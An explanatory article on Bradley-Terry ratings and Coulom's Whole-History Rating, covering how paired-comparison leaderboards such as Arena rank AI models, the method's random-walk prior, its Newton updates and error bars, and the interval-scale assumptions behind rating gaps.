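# Time-varying Bradley-Terry ratings for AI models: what Whole-History Rating measures and where its assumptions fail

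## Paired comparisons, rating scales and AI leaderboards

Whole-History Rating (WHR) is a statistical method for estimating how strong competitors are, and how their strength changes over time, from a record of who beat whom. Rémi Coulom published it in 2008 and tested it on players of the board game Go. WHR is one of many methods based on paired comparisons, in which each observation involves two competitors and one winner. These methods use many such results to estimate a numerical rating for each competitor. Chess organisations have ranked players this way for more than sixty years. Since 2023, websites have used much the same arithmetic to rank AI models from the votes of visitors, who read two answers to the same request and choose the better one.

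The best known of these sites is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first at 1527 points (Arena, 2026). Around September 2026 Arena listed GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 1475 points, a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba at 1382, and a fine-tuned version of Google's older Gemma 2 at 1280. The gaps are 93 and 102 points. Does a gap of about 100 points mean the same near the top of the table as near the bottom, or the same this year as last?

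### The Bradley-Terry formula

An answer has to start with the formula behind the points, the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each competitor has a positive strength, written γ, and the chance of winning is that competitor's share of the two strengths:

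P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A's odds of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The formula depends only on the two strengths, not on the date, the request or the person judging.

Logarithms are easier to work with than strengths. The natural rating r is ln γ, and the win probability then depends only on the difference between two ratings, through the S-shaped logistic curve:

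P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The Elo scale used in chess expresses the same quantity in other units, R = 400 log₁₀ γ, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* calls the Elo scale "rather arbitrary and inconvenient" and uses natural units for most calculations. One natural unit is about 173.7 Elo points.

| Gap in Elo points | Gap in natural units | Odds for the stronger side | Chance that it wins |
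|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

For the models above, the formula gives GLM-5.3-Flash a 63% chance of beating the Qwen3 model, and the Qwen3 model a 64% chance of beating the Gemma. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds, so GLM-5.3-Flash should beat the Gemma about 75% of the time (odds of 1.71 × 1.80, or about 3.07). The gaps are much smaller at the top of the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over the runner-up in November gives it a predicted win rate of 51%.

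Ratings can't be observed directly, so they have to be estimated from results. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Suppose A and B meet 100 times and A wins 64. A gap of 0 or 400 points between their ratings would make that record very unlikely. The record is most probable if the gap predicts a 64% win rate for A, which corresponds to 100 points.

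With three competitors, the ratings usually cannot match every pair's results. Suppose B also beats C in 64 of 100 games, but A beats C in only 70 of 100. Two gaps of 100 points would predict 76 wins for A over C, six too many. The best compromise shrinks each gap to about 83 points and predicts 62, 62 and 72 wins. These predictions are slightly off for every pair, but each competitor's predicted total matches its actual total, which for A is 134 wins. A leaderboard with hundreds of models is a similar compromise over many thousands of pairs, some of which were never compared directly. Fang and colleagues note that a common ranking is possible only if the comparisons connect all the competitors, directly or through others.

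### What kind of scale this is

Scales differ in which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner-up may have lost by a tenth of a second or by a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same amount everywhere, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful; for example, a four-kilogram bag weighs twice as much as a two-kilogram one.

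In the Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of two competitors' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A competitor with twice the strength of another has odds of 2 to 1, and one with a strength of zero would never win. Ratings are the logarithms of strengths, so their differences are meaningful, but their ratios are not. A model rated 1500 is not one and a half times as good as a model rated 1000. If votes follow the formula, a 100-point gap represents the same odds at 1500 as at 1300. The formula implies conditions that can be checked, such as whether the gaps between pairs add up.

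Even then, equal increases in the rating gap do not produce equal increases in win rate. The first 100 points raise the favourite's win rate by 14 percentage points, from 50% to 64%. The next 100 add only 12, and the 200 after that add 15. Each additional 100 points multiplies the favourite's odds of winning by the same factor.

The zero is a matter of convention. Add 500 to every rating and all the predictions stay as they were, which is why Fang and colleagues describe the model as identifiable only up to an additive constant. Analysts settle the matter by making the ratings sum to zero, say, or by giving one competitor a fixed value. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that Arena's team normally multiplied its coefficients by 400 and added 1,000, to land in the range familiar from chess, and they call the step "purely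 cosmetic". (Multiplying by 400 gives true Elo points only if the coefficients are base-10 logarithms. For natural logarithms the factor is 173.7.)

Because the zero point is arbitrary, comparing ratings from two tables can mislead. In December 2023 the top model on the site, GPT-4-Turbo, had 1217 points. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's post about the site's ranking software, includes a sample fit to votes released in July 2025, in which the top model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has 1124. The apparent drop of 93 points is not evidence of how the two models compare, because each fit has its own zero. Comparing this year's models with last year's therefore requires more than the Bradley-Terry formula.

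### Four families of rating system

Rating systems differ mainly in what they do with time, and Coulom sorts them on that basis.

A static fit gives each competitor one rating for the whole period. The order of the results makes no difference to it.

Incremental systems, such as Elo and Glicko, keep a rating for each player and adjust it after every game. In Elo, the adjustment is a constant K times the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. With K at 20, a player rated 100 points above their opponent gains about 7 points for a win and drops about 13 for a loss. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is. NVIDIA uses a later version, Glicko-2, in a tool for comparing the output of AI models.

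The weakness of incremental systems is that they do not reassess old results. In Coulom's example, two newcomers play many games against each other and none against anyone else. Those games give information about how the two compare with each other but not about how either compares with other players. If one of them then plays established players and her rating changes, the other's should change too, but an incremental system leaves it the same.

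A third family of methods fits a static model but gives older games less weight. This tracks progress, but if a player stops for a while, their past games lose most of their weight, and their rating can jump when they return.

Whole-history methods such as WHR keep every result at full weight and estimate a rating curve over time for each competitor instead of a single number. They fit all the curves together, so a game played today can also change the estimate of how strong a competitor was last year. To limit sudden jumps in the curves, Coulom adds a random-walk prior, which assumes that ratings drift in small, independent steps.

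### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena has used two of the four methods. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, began with Elo and found that the ratings varied considerably. It tried adjusting K, then began computing Elo scores for 1,000 shuffled orders of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the move to a static Bradley-Terry fit and gave two reasons. The site had the complete record of votes, so it did not need a method that updates one game at a time. Most of the models were also static, so their performance should not change.

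A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks one (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026). The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next round. Only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the rankings (Arena's *FAQ*). Since May 2026 the site has also counted votes from some ordinary one-model chats that it turns into battles (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026).

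Arena does not count every vote. In July 2025 it tightened its filters, removing surplus copies of very common prompts, which eliminated around 10% of submitted votes, and conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which eliminated less than 4%. Two months later it began to drop votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a new model appears on the board once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

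The remaining votes go into Arena-Rank, the open-source package that LMArena released for computing its leaderboards. Its core is a logistic regression, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write out in full in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each vote becomes a row of numbers with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, together with a record of which side won. The regression uses the maximum likelihood fit described above to find the coefficients that make those outcomes most probable, and these coefficients are the ratings.

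Arena departs from the textbook version by giving less weight to each vote from a pair of models that meets often. The text leaderboard also has a version with extra terms for style, such as an answer's length and formatting. A rating gap on that version predicts how votes would split between two answers alike in style, so the percentages in the table need not match the raw share of votes that a model wins. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases it had found in the votes from converted chats. None of these terms depends on the date of a vote.

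Each score has a margin of error. For a model that wins about half its votes against opponents with well-established ratings, the 95% margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. At the minimum of 1,000 votes, that would be about 22 points either way. One table from Arena fits this rule well: the leader stands at 1526 ± 10 after 4,273 votes, and the runner-up at 1522 ± 5 after 20,779. Arena uses the margins to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could hold if every score lay somewhere within its margin. The leader's spread runs from first to third, because the third model, at 1511 ± 6, could be as high as 1517 while the leader could be as low as 1516. The margins cover only the chance variation in which votes came in, so they would be just as narrow if the Bradley-Terry formula fitted the votes badly.

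Many evaluations use an AI model instead of human voters as the judge. Arena now does this too for new releases. Its AutoEval system has the new model answer real prompts from the site, and a reward model (a model trained on past votes to score answers) estimates how likely each answer is to win. Arena then applies its usual ranking method to these estimates. For models released after April 2026, Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between this ranking and the one from human votes.

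A judge can be much less reliable than that on single votes. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar site where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. The best AI judge tested there agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Both findings can hold because they concern different judges and tasks, and because errors on single votes largely cancel over thousands of votes, as long as they don't all lean the same way.

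The underlying fit is static, whoever casts the votes. Coulom's paper describes static systems as appropriate for rating people over a short period "or for rating computers". A program that nobody alters should play as well in June as it did in January. But the paper illustrates its method with the rating curve of CrazyStone, Coulom's own Go program, which improved a lot during 2007 while keeping the same name on the server.

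LMSYS warned that companies can change the models they host without notice, and in 2023 it split GPT-4 into two dated versions for that reason. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. LMSYS offered three possible explanations for the gap. Voters might really have preferred the older version. The comparison might have been unfair, because the older version had left the site before the newer rivals arrived. Or the voters and their requests might have changed over the summer, which could produce a gap between two versions of equal quality.

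## How Whole-History Rating turns a record of results into rating curves

WHR gives a competitor a separate rating for each date it competed. Its input is a list of results, each with two names, a winner and a date. Coulom measures time in whole days, so all of a player's games on one day share a rating. A Go player who was active on 200 days has 200 ratings, and joining them in date order gives the player's curve.

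Most players finish only a few games in a day, and a rating based on three games would mostly reflect luck. WHR therefore links each rating to the player's ratings on nearby days, on the assumption that strength rarely changes much from one day to the next. The best curves fit both the results and this assumption.

### What the model contains

For each game, WHR puts the two competitors' ratings on that day into the Bradley-Terry formula to get the probability of the recorded result. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, the quantity a static fit maximises.

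The link between dates is the random-walk prior. (A prior is an assumption about the ratings that applies before any results come in.) It treats the change in a competitor's rating between two dates as a random draw from a normal distribution:

r(t₂) − r(t₁) ~ Normal(0, w² × |t₂ − t₁|)

The average change is zero, so a player's rating is as likely to rise as to fall. The variance of the change is w² times the elapsed time, with the same w² for every player. The typical change therefore grows with the square root of time, and doubles when the interval is four times as long. Changes over separate periods are independent, so a player who gained 200 points last year is no more likely than anyone else to gain this year.

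The prior penalizes changes in rating. Each change lowers the log-probability by the square of the change divided by twice its variance. With w² at 14 Elo² per day, the value that suited Coulom's Go data best, the penalty for a 100-point rise is 1.0 if it takes a year and 357 if it happens overnight. By comparison, losing an even game lowers the log-probability by 0.7. A few surprising results can therefore support a gradual rise, but an overnight one would need hundreds. If w² is zero, ratings cannot change and WHR becomes a static fit. If w² is very large, the penalty nearly vanishes and each date's rating depends only on that date's results.

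A player who has won every game would have an infinite maximum likelihood rating, because a higher rating always makes an unbroken run of wins more probable. Coulom prevents this by adding two virtual games on the day of the player's first real game, a win and a loss against an imaginary opponent rated zero. If a newcomer beats a real opponent rated zero ten times out of ten, the virtual games make the record 11 wins in 12. The newcomer's rating is then 417 points, which corresponds to odds of 11 to 1 against an opponent rated zero. The imaginary opponent also fixes the zero point of the scale, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

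Virtual games act as a prior on ratings. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) describes a family of priors in terms of a team's chance of beating an opponent of log-strength zero. One virtual win and one virtual loss give a bell-shaped prior from that family, centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 315 Elo points. This prior disadvantages strong newcomers. On the Go forum Life in 19x19, a player commenting on Coulom's paper objected that someone who enters the system at a high level would take some time to reach an accurate rating, and that the strongest newcomers would be affected most. Another commenter suggested starting each player at the rank they claim.

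Put together, the quantity that WHR maximises is:

ln p = Σ ln P(result of each game) − Σ (r(t₂) − r(t₁))² / (2w²(t₂ − t₁)) + constant

The first sum includes the virtual games. The second runs over every pair of neighbouring dates in every competitor's history. The curves that maximize the total are the most probable ones given the results. Statisticians call these curves the maximum a posteriori estimate.

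### A Newton step by hand

WHR searches for this maximum with Newton's method, which approximates the log-probability around the current guess by a parabola, then moves to the parabola's highest point. The parabola matches the log-probability's slope and curvature at the current guess. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope for a rating is the number of wins minus the number that the current ratings predict. Each game adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the predicted chance of winning. An even game adds 0.25, the most possible, and a game with a 95% favourite adds less than 0.05, because its result gives little information about the exact ratings.

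Suppose a player plays ten games on each of two dates against an opponent whose rating is fixed at zero, and wins six on the first date and eight on the second. The random walk has a variance of 0.4 between the dates, which is a standard deviation of 110 Elo points. At 14 Elo² per day, that variance takes about 2.4 years to build up. This example leaves out the virtual games to keep the arithmetic short.

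Start with both ratings at zero. The formula then predicts five wins on each date, so the slopes are 1 and 3. Ten even games give each date a curvature of 2.5. The link adds 1/0.4, also 2.5, to each date's curvature, and a term of the same size connects the two ratings. Newton's step is the solution of two equations:

5r₁ − 2.5r₂ = 1

−2.5r₁ + 5r₂ = 3

Adding half of the first equation to the second eliminates r₁ and leaves 3.75r₂ = 3.5, so r₂ = 0.93. Substituting that into the first equation gives r₁ = 0.67. Without the link, the equations would be 2.5r₁ = 1 and 2.5r₂ = 3, which give r₁ = 0.40 and r₂ = 1.20.

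| | First date (6 wins of 10) | Second date (8 wins of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No link, one step | 0.40 (69 Elo) | 1.20 (208 Elo) |
| No link, final | 0.41 (70 Elo) | 1.39 (241 Elo) |
| With link, one step | 0.67 (116 Elo) | 0.93 (162 Elo) |
| With link, final | 0.71 (123 Elo) | 0.99 (172 Elo) |

The link draws the two ratings together. After one Newton step, their average is 0.80 with or without the link, but the link narrows the gap between them from 0.80 to 0.27. This amounts to treating most of the difference between six wins and eight as luck, which is reasonable for samples of ten games. After a second step, the linked ratings match their final values to two decimal places.

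If the player wins five games on the second date instead of eight, the right-hand sides of the equations become 1 and 0, and the step gives 0.27 and 0.13, or 46 and 23 Elo points. The first date's rating drops from 116 to 46 even though its results are unchanged. In this example, each extra win on the second date adds 46 points to that date's rating and 23 points to the earlier one.

### Scaling up to millions of games

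A player with four dates has four equations. The random walk connects each date only to the ones immediately before and after it, so the matrix of curvatures has this pattern, where a dot marks an entry that can differ from zero:

```
•  •  0  0
•  •  •  0
0  •  •  •
0  0  •  •
```

Such a matrix is called tridiagonal. For a player with 1,000 dates, at most 2,998 of its million entries are nonzero. As in the hand calculation, a forward sweep eliminates the first rating from the second equation, the second from the third, and so on to the last date, and a backward sweep then fills in the answers. Doubling the number of dates doubles the work, whereas with a full matrix the usual methods would take eight times as much.

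Adjusting a player's whole history at once matters because the model penalises differences between neighbouring ratings. Suppose the two dates in the ten-game example were one day apart, with a drift of 14 Elo² per day. If an algorithm moved only the first rating, the penalty would stop it after less than a tenth of an Elo point. Moving both together would take them to about 139 points in one step. Coulom therefore rejects methods that optimise one rating at a time, including the one used by Edo, an earlier system for historical chess ratings.

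Doing the same for all players at once would take too much computation when there are many of them. According to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), each round of Newton's method on a static fit takes time proportional to the cube of the number of competitors, which "quickly becomes prohibitive". Updating all the ratings together is practical in a small field. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) describes a system for evaluating language-model agents in games that does this, with a normal prior on each rating and no term for time. To handle hundreds of thousands of players, WHR updates one player's entire curve while holding all the opponents' curves fixed, then moves to the next player, and repeats the round until the curves stop changing.

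The full database of KGS, an online Go server, contained 213,426 players and 10.8 million games. Coulom ran 200 rounds on it in about seven minutes, using one thread of an Intel Core 2 Duo. When a new game comes in, WHR can start from the existing curves and apply one Newton step to each of the two players, which takes less than a millisecond. This is slightly less accurate, so an occasional round over all players corrects the remaining errors.

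Because each update uses the opponents' latest curves, a result also reaches players who took no part in it. Renju News' *Whole-History Rating (WHR) and Renju Rating* gives an example from renju, a board game in which players try to place five stones in a row. Four players start level. In one tournament A draws with C, and B draws with D. In a later tournament A draws with B, and C beats D. Elo leaves A and B equal. WHR puts A slightly ahead, because A's earlier draw was against the player who now looks stronger. With no drift and one pair of virtual games each, A ends about 15 points above zero and B about 15 below. (Renju News counts a draw as half a win and half a loss.)

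### Between games, and the error bars

WHR estimates ratings only for dates with games. Between two such dates, the curve is a straight line because that is the most probable path of a random walk. In the two-date example, the estimate midway is 0.85, or 148 Elo points. After a player's last game, the best estimate stays constant.

This can make a curve rise before the games that show the improvement. On the same Go forum, a reader of Coulom's paper was puzzled that the rating of the program CrazyStone climbed during a period when it played no games. The rating rose because the program was much stronger when it returned. The curve estimates what the rating probably was, given everything that happened later, and may differ considerably from the rating users would have seen at the time.

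The same matrix of curvatures also determines the uncertainty. If the peak is sharply curved, even a small change to a rating makes the results much less probable, so the uncertainty is small. Inverting the matrix gives the variance of each rating and the covariance between dates. In the two-date example, the standard deviations at the peak are 95 and 98 Elo points, compared with 112 and 137 without the link, because the results at each date also inform the rating at the other. Midway between the dates, the standard deviation rises to 101 because the rating could have changed in between.

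These figures treat the opponents' ratings as known. Coulom makes this simplification because the covariance matrix for all players at all dates would be too large to compute. The simplification makes the error bars too narrow. Suppose B plays 100 games against an anchor, a competitor whose rating stays fixed at zero, and wins half. A plays 100 games against B and nobody else, and also wins half. Without drift or virtual games, 100 evenly split games estimate the gap between two competitors with a standard deviation of 35 Elo points. A's distance from the anchor is the sum of two such gaps, so its standard deviation should be 49 points, but WHR gives 35 because it treats B's rating as exact.

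B's error bar is also too narrow. WHR counts all 200 of B's games as evidence about B and reports 25 points. The correct figure is 35, because A has no other opponents and the games against A therefore give no information about how far B is from the anchor. A new AI model that has mostly been compared with other new models is in the same position as A.

For the gap between A and B, the error goes the other way. Combining their two reported error bars as if independent gives 43 points, although their direct games determine the gap to within 35. Calculating the gap's uncertainty correctly requires the covariance between the two players' ratings. *How exceptional was the Big Three era?* (2026), a study of men's tennis, similarly rejects historical comparisons that give each player a single curve without uncertainty, because any claim based on the curves should include their uncertainty.

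Some evidence suggests that ignoring these covariances does little harm to forecasts. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser, 2019) compared an exact calculation with one that treats competitors' ratings as independent, using 6,382 basketball games from 2000 to 2005. The forecasts had the same accuracy to four decimal places. But the data set has only 32 teams, with about 400 games each, so it is weak evidence about the error bars of a competitor linked to the rest of the record through only one or two opponents.

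### The test on the KGS Go server

Coulom tested WHR by predicting the winners of Go games from earlier results. The data were rated KGS games without a handicap and with 6.5 points of compensation for the player who moves second. The training set had 726,648 games from November 2000 to May 2005, and Coulom tuned each method to predict as many of their winners as possible. The test set had 2,331,757 games from then until October 2007. A prediction counted as correct if the player with the higher rating won, and as half correct if the ratings were equal.

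| Method | Training set | Test set | Tuned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 56.001% | 55.121% | K = 20 |
| Glicko | 56.184% | 55.522% | initial standard deviation 150 Elo, drift 20 Elo² per day |
| TrueSkill | 56.212% | 55.536% | initial variance 0.5, drift 0.000975 per game (its own units) |
| Bayeselo (static) | 56.216% | 55.671% | 1 virtual win and 1 virtual loss |
| Decayed history | 56.260% | 55.698% | the same, with a decay time of 400 days |
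| WHR | 56.356% | 55.793% | 1.2 virtual wins and 1.2 virtual losses, drift 14 Elo² per day |

All the scores are close to 50% because the server matches players of similar strength, which makes winners hard to predict. WHR came first by small margins. Among the 2.3 million test games, it picked about 15,700 more winners than Elo and about 2,800 more than the static fit. Coulom estimates that a lead of 0.091 percentage points on the test set is enough for 95% confidence that one method is better, and WHR led decayed history by 0.095 points. The comparison may be somewhat more sensitive than his estimate implies, since all the methods predicted the same games.

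The static fit beat Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on the test set even though it assumes strength never changes. Like WHR, it uses the complete record, and its lead over Elo was about four-fifths as large as WHR's. So in this test, reanalyzing old results mattered more than letting ratings change over time.

The fitted drift is low as well. A variance of 14 Elo² per day adds up to 5,110 Elo² over a year, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 71 points. Under the model, about two-thirds of players should end a year within 71 points of where they began. Coulom found the low drift surprising, because many KGS players were beginners who improved a great deal during the test period, and suggested that the many experienced players had outweighed them. He calls using a single drift rate for everyone "an important inaccuracy" and lists modeling beginners' faster progress among the refinements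 that Go would need.

A beginner's gain of 400 points in a year is more than five standard deviations under the prior. With enough games the results will outweigh the prior, but with few games the curve will understate the rise and spread it over too long a period. The curve also makes sudden changes look gradual, such as when a provider replaces the system behind a model name. Forecasts for learners are even worse, because the random walk has no direction, so the forecast stays level even for someone who has improved every month. A higher w² would let the curve follow the beginner more closely, but it would also make every experienced player's curve react more to luck.

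A larger limitation of the test, for anyone interpreting the size of a rating gap, is that a method could get every gap wrong and still match WHR's 55.793%. The share of winners predicted depends only on which of two players has the higher rating. If three players' ratings changed from 0, 100 and 200 to 0, 1 and 1,000, the predictions and the score would stay the same.

A score that uses the stated probabilities can detect this. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability forecast for the actual result, averaged over games, and lower is better. Suppose the favourites win 64 games out of 100. One method gave them a 64% chance each time and another gave them 95%. Both picked the winner in 64% of games, but the first has a log loss of 0.65 and the second 1.11, which is worse than the 0.69 that comes from forecasting 50% for every game.

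The choice of score also affects the fitted model. Coulom chose the drift of 14 Elo² per day because it predicted the most winners, and tuning for log loss might have led to a different value. Because players on KGS were closely matched, their games also show little about whether a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The forum commenter who raised the problem of strong newcomers doubted this part of the model too, noting that the US Chess Federation had changed its own formula after it worked badly for large rating differences.

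### Whole-History Rating outside Go

*Estimation of Climbing Route Difficulty using Whole-History Rating* (Scarff, 2020), a later test on rock climbing, does report log loss. It treats each attempt at a route as a game between climber and route, which the climber wins by reaching the top without falling or resting on the equipment. Only the climbers' ratings change over time. The data were 236,095 attempts by 3,000 climbers on 8,917 Australian routes, taken from the logbooks of a climbing website.

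Scarff replaced the virtual games with normal priors, which allow different settings for climbers and routes. The model also used time steps of weeks instead of days, because climbers often try a route for several days until they succeed, and a daily model might show the final success as a jump in skill. After trying the model on part of the data, Scarff used judgement to set the drift for climbers at one natural unit a year, or 174 Elo points, which is more than twice the figure for Go.

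The model correctly predicted the outcome of 85.1% of attempts left out of the fit, compared with 72.7% for always predicting success. Its log loss was 0.373, compared with 0.585 for a forecast that gives every attempt the average success rate. The average error also stayed close to zero across easy and hard routes. Scarff presents the results as difficulty on an interval scale, and these checks together support that better than accuracy alone would.

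They still do not test forecasting, because Scarff split the attempts into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine, without separating earlier attempts from later ones. The model could therefore use a climber's later successes to predict an earlier attempt. The data also depend on what climbers choose to record, and Scarff removed everyone who had logged only successes.

Renju News argues that WHR rates renju players more accurately than the official Elo list, which ignores games between two newcomers. It supports this with worked examples but does not test predictions.

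### Other models of change over time

Edo, the chess rating system that Rod Edwards created in 2004, uses almost the same model. It treats one player in different years as different players and links them with imaginary matches. In an example from ChessBase's *historical chess ratings dynamically presented* (2016), the English master Howard Staunton of 1845 plays 30 games against the Staunton of 1844, and the match ends 15–15. Thirty even games have a curvature of 7.5, so for small changes the match is equivalent to a random walk with a standard deviation of 63 Elo points a year, close to the 71 that Coulom fitted for Go. Edo penalizes very large changes somewhat less than a random walk does. Coulom expected Edo to predict about as well as WHR and to differ mainly in speed.

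*TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2007) applied similar ideas to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006. Its model keeps the random walk, in yearly steps, but changes the link function, the curve that turns a rating difference into a win probability. Each player's performance in a game varies randomly around their skill, and the better performance wins unless the two are close enough for the game to be drawn. If performances are normally distributed, the link function is the probit curve, which has almost the same S shape as the logistic. The algorithm also differs. It passes information forwards and backwards through the years until the estimates settle, and tracks a mean and a variance for each player throughout, whereas WHR first finds the peak and then measures its width.

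Dangauthier and colleagues chose the drift by how probable it made the recorded results as a whole, so their choice depended on probabilities and not only on the order of players. The best value lay between no drift at all and no connection between years. Their curve for Bobby Fischer shows the effect of a long absence. His uncertainty grows after 1972 and shrinks again as his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky approaches. Landfried and Mocskos (2025), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, provide current software for the method in Julia, Python and R. They argue that systems which pass information only from past to future cannot give reliable starting estimates or comparable ratings for distant dates. (Passing it both ways still cannot reveal a change that affects every competitor equally, because such a change leaves all the win probabilities as they were.)

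Filtering estimates a rating at a given time from the results up to then, and smoothing also uses later results. Elo and Glicko's running ratings are filtered, and WHR's curves are smoothed. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) plots both kinds of curve for the football club Tottenham, and the smoothed one reacts much less to single results. Smoothing is the better choice for judging the past. A forecast of the next match can't use later results, so smoothing helps only indirectly, by improving the estimates of how strong earlier opponents were.

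More elaborate models do not always forecast better. In Duffield and colleagues' tests on women's tennis, Elo had a log loss of 0.636 on matches from a later year, and the best of their models that track uncertainty had 0.635. The gap was wider in chess, at 1.001 against 0.972. Their comparison did not include WHR.

Other methods drop the random walk. Lu, Shi and Tian (2025), in *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, estimate strengths at a given date by giving more weight to comparisons made shortly before or after it. They then sort competitors into groups of similar strength and look for dates on which the groups change. This suits a field in which competitors move between tiers. Their method also makes the strengths add up to one at every date, so the estimates can't show the field as a whole improving.

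Maystre and colleagues also use a probability model for each curve, a Gaussian process, but let the analyst choose the curve's typical shape. Ratings can follow a random walk, return to a long-run average, have a steady trend or combine several of these. WHR's random walk is a special case. *Gaussian Process Priors for Dynamic Paired Comparison Modelling* (2019) uses the same method and points out that the method, unlike Glicko, does not need to divide time into periods. Maystre and colleagues use the earlier 70% of each data set to choose the best shape, then forecast each remaining game from all results up to the day before. The table gives the log loss for each method.

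| Sport | Static fit | Elo | TrueSkill | Flexible model | Best shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.552 | steady trend plus random walk |
| Basketball | 0.692 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.630 | fixed level plus drift that returns to average |
| Football (national teams) | 0.929 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.926 | fixed level plus drift that returns to average |
| Chess, 1950–1980 | 1.030 | 1.035 | 1.030 | 1.026 | fixed level plus random walk |

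(Football and chess have higher figures because they allow draws. Guessing would score 1.099 there and 0.693 in the other two.)

The static fit beats Elo in football and chess, as it did on KGS. In basketball, where the data span more than seventy years, a single fixed rating per team is barely better than guessing. The best shape for chess is very close to WHR's prior. The best model for tennis adds a trend, which a memoryless random walk cannot represent. A trend would also suit Coulom's beginners.

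Maystre and colleagues used the probit curve for these forecasts, then tried the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model on the basketball and football data. In both sports, the two curves gave the same log loss to three decimal places, so these forecasts give no reason to prefer either.

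## When win probabilities yield an interval scale

The choice between the logistic and probit curves hardly affected Maystre and colleagues' forecasts, but it can still matter when reading the gaps in a rating table, because an analyst inverts the link function to convert a win rate into a gap.

The general model is P(i beats j) = F(u_i − u_j), where u is a rating and F is a curve that rises with the rating gap and equals 50% when the gap is zero. If the analyst knows F, each win probability gives one gap, F⁻¹(P), and only the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

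Some of this still holds if F is unknown. A higher win rate still means a larger gap, and equal win rates mean equal gaps. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, B is halfway between A and C whatever F is. If each competitor in a series beats the next 64% of the time, their ratings are equally spaced, and larger gaps can be measured by counting the steps. All of this assumes that a single set of ratings determines the win rates.

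### Scales without a formula

Economists and philosophers studied that assumption in the 1950s, for a person choosing repeatedly between two options. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, write P(a,b) for the probability that the person picks a over b, and look for numbers u such that

P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Such numbers can exist only if the choices satisfy the quadruple condition, under which P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) implies P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). The condition follows because the first inequality means u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), which rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). For players, if A's lead over B is at least as large as C's lead over D, then A's lead over C must be at least as large as B's lead over D.

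Deriving the numbers from the quadruple condition requires a rich set of options. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the best-known result in 1958. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) gives a version in which the condition is sufficient if the set is also "solvable". This means that for any π strictly between 0 and 1 with P(a,b) ≥ π ≥ P(a,c), some option e in the set has P(a,e) = π. Davidson and Marschak's summary of Debreu's theorem adds a third requirement, that P(a,c) vary continuously with P(a,b) and P(b,c). Their own theorem requires, among other things, a midpoint between any two options. Both theorems yield an interval scale without any formula for F. The numbers are unique up to a linear transformation, so the analyst may choose the zero and the unit, and the choice probabilities determine the rest.

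No leaderboard is rich in this sense, since it has a finite number of models and there are gaps between their win rates. For finite sets, the quadruple condition does not even guarantee that suitable numbers exist, as Ryan notes, citing a 1964 result by Dana Scott. Where they do exist, the win rates usually don't fix their exact spacing. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. Without a formula for F, these win rates show only that A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C. If C is at 0 and A is at 1, B can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

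Each new competitor adds inequalities and narrows the range of possible ratings. Davidson and Marschak report that, in the special case of equally spaced ratings, the scale is unique even without assuming continuity.

Their theory also excludes probabilities of 0 and 1. People always prefer six cents to five, and $50,000 to nothing. By the definition above, the two differences in value would be equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". Likewise, if a new AI model beats two old ones every time, its results do not show which of the two is further behind.

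### The product rule for odds

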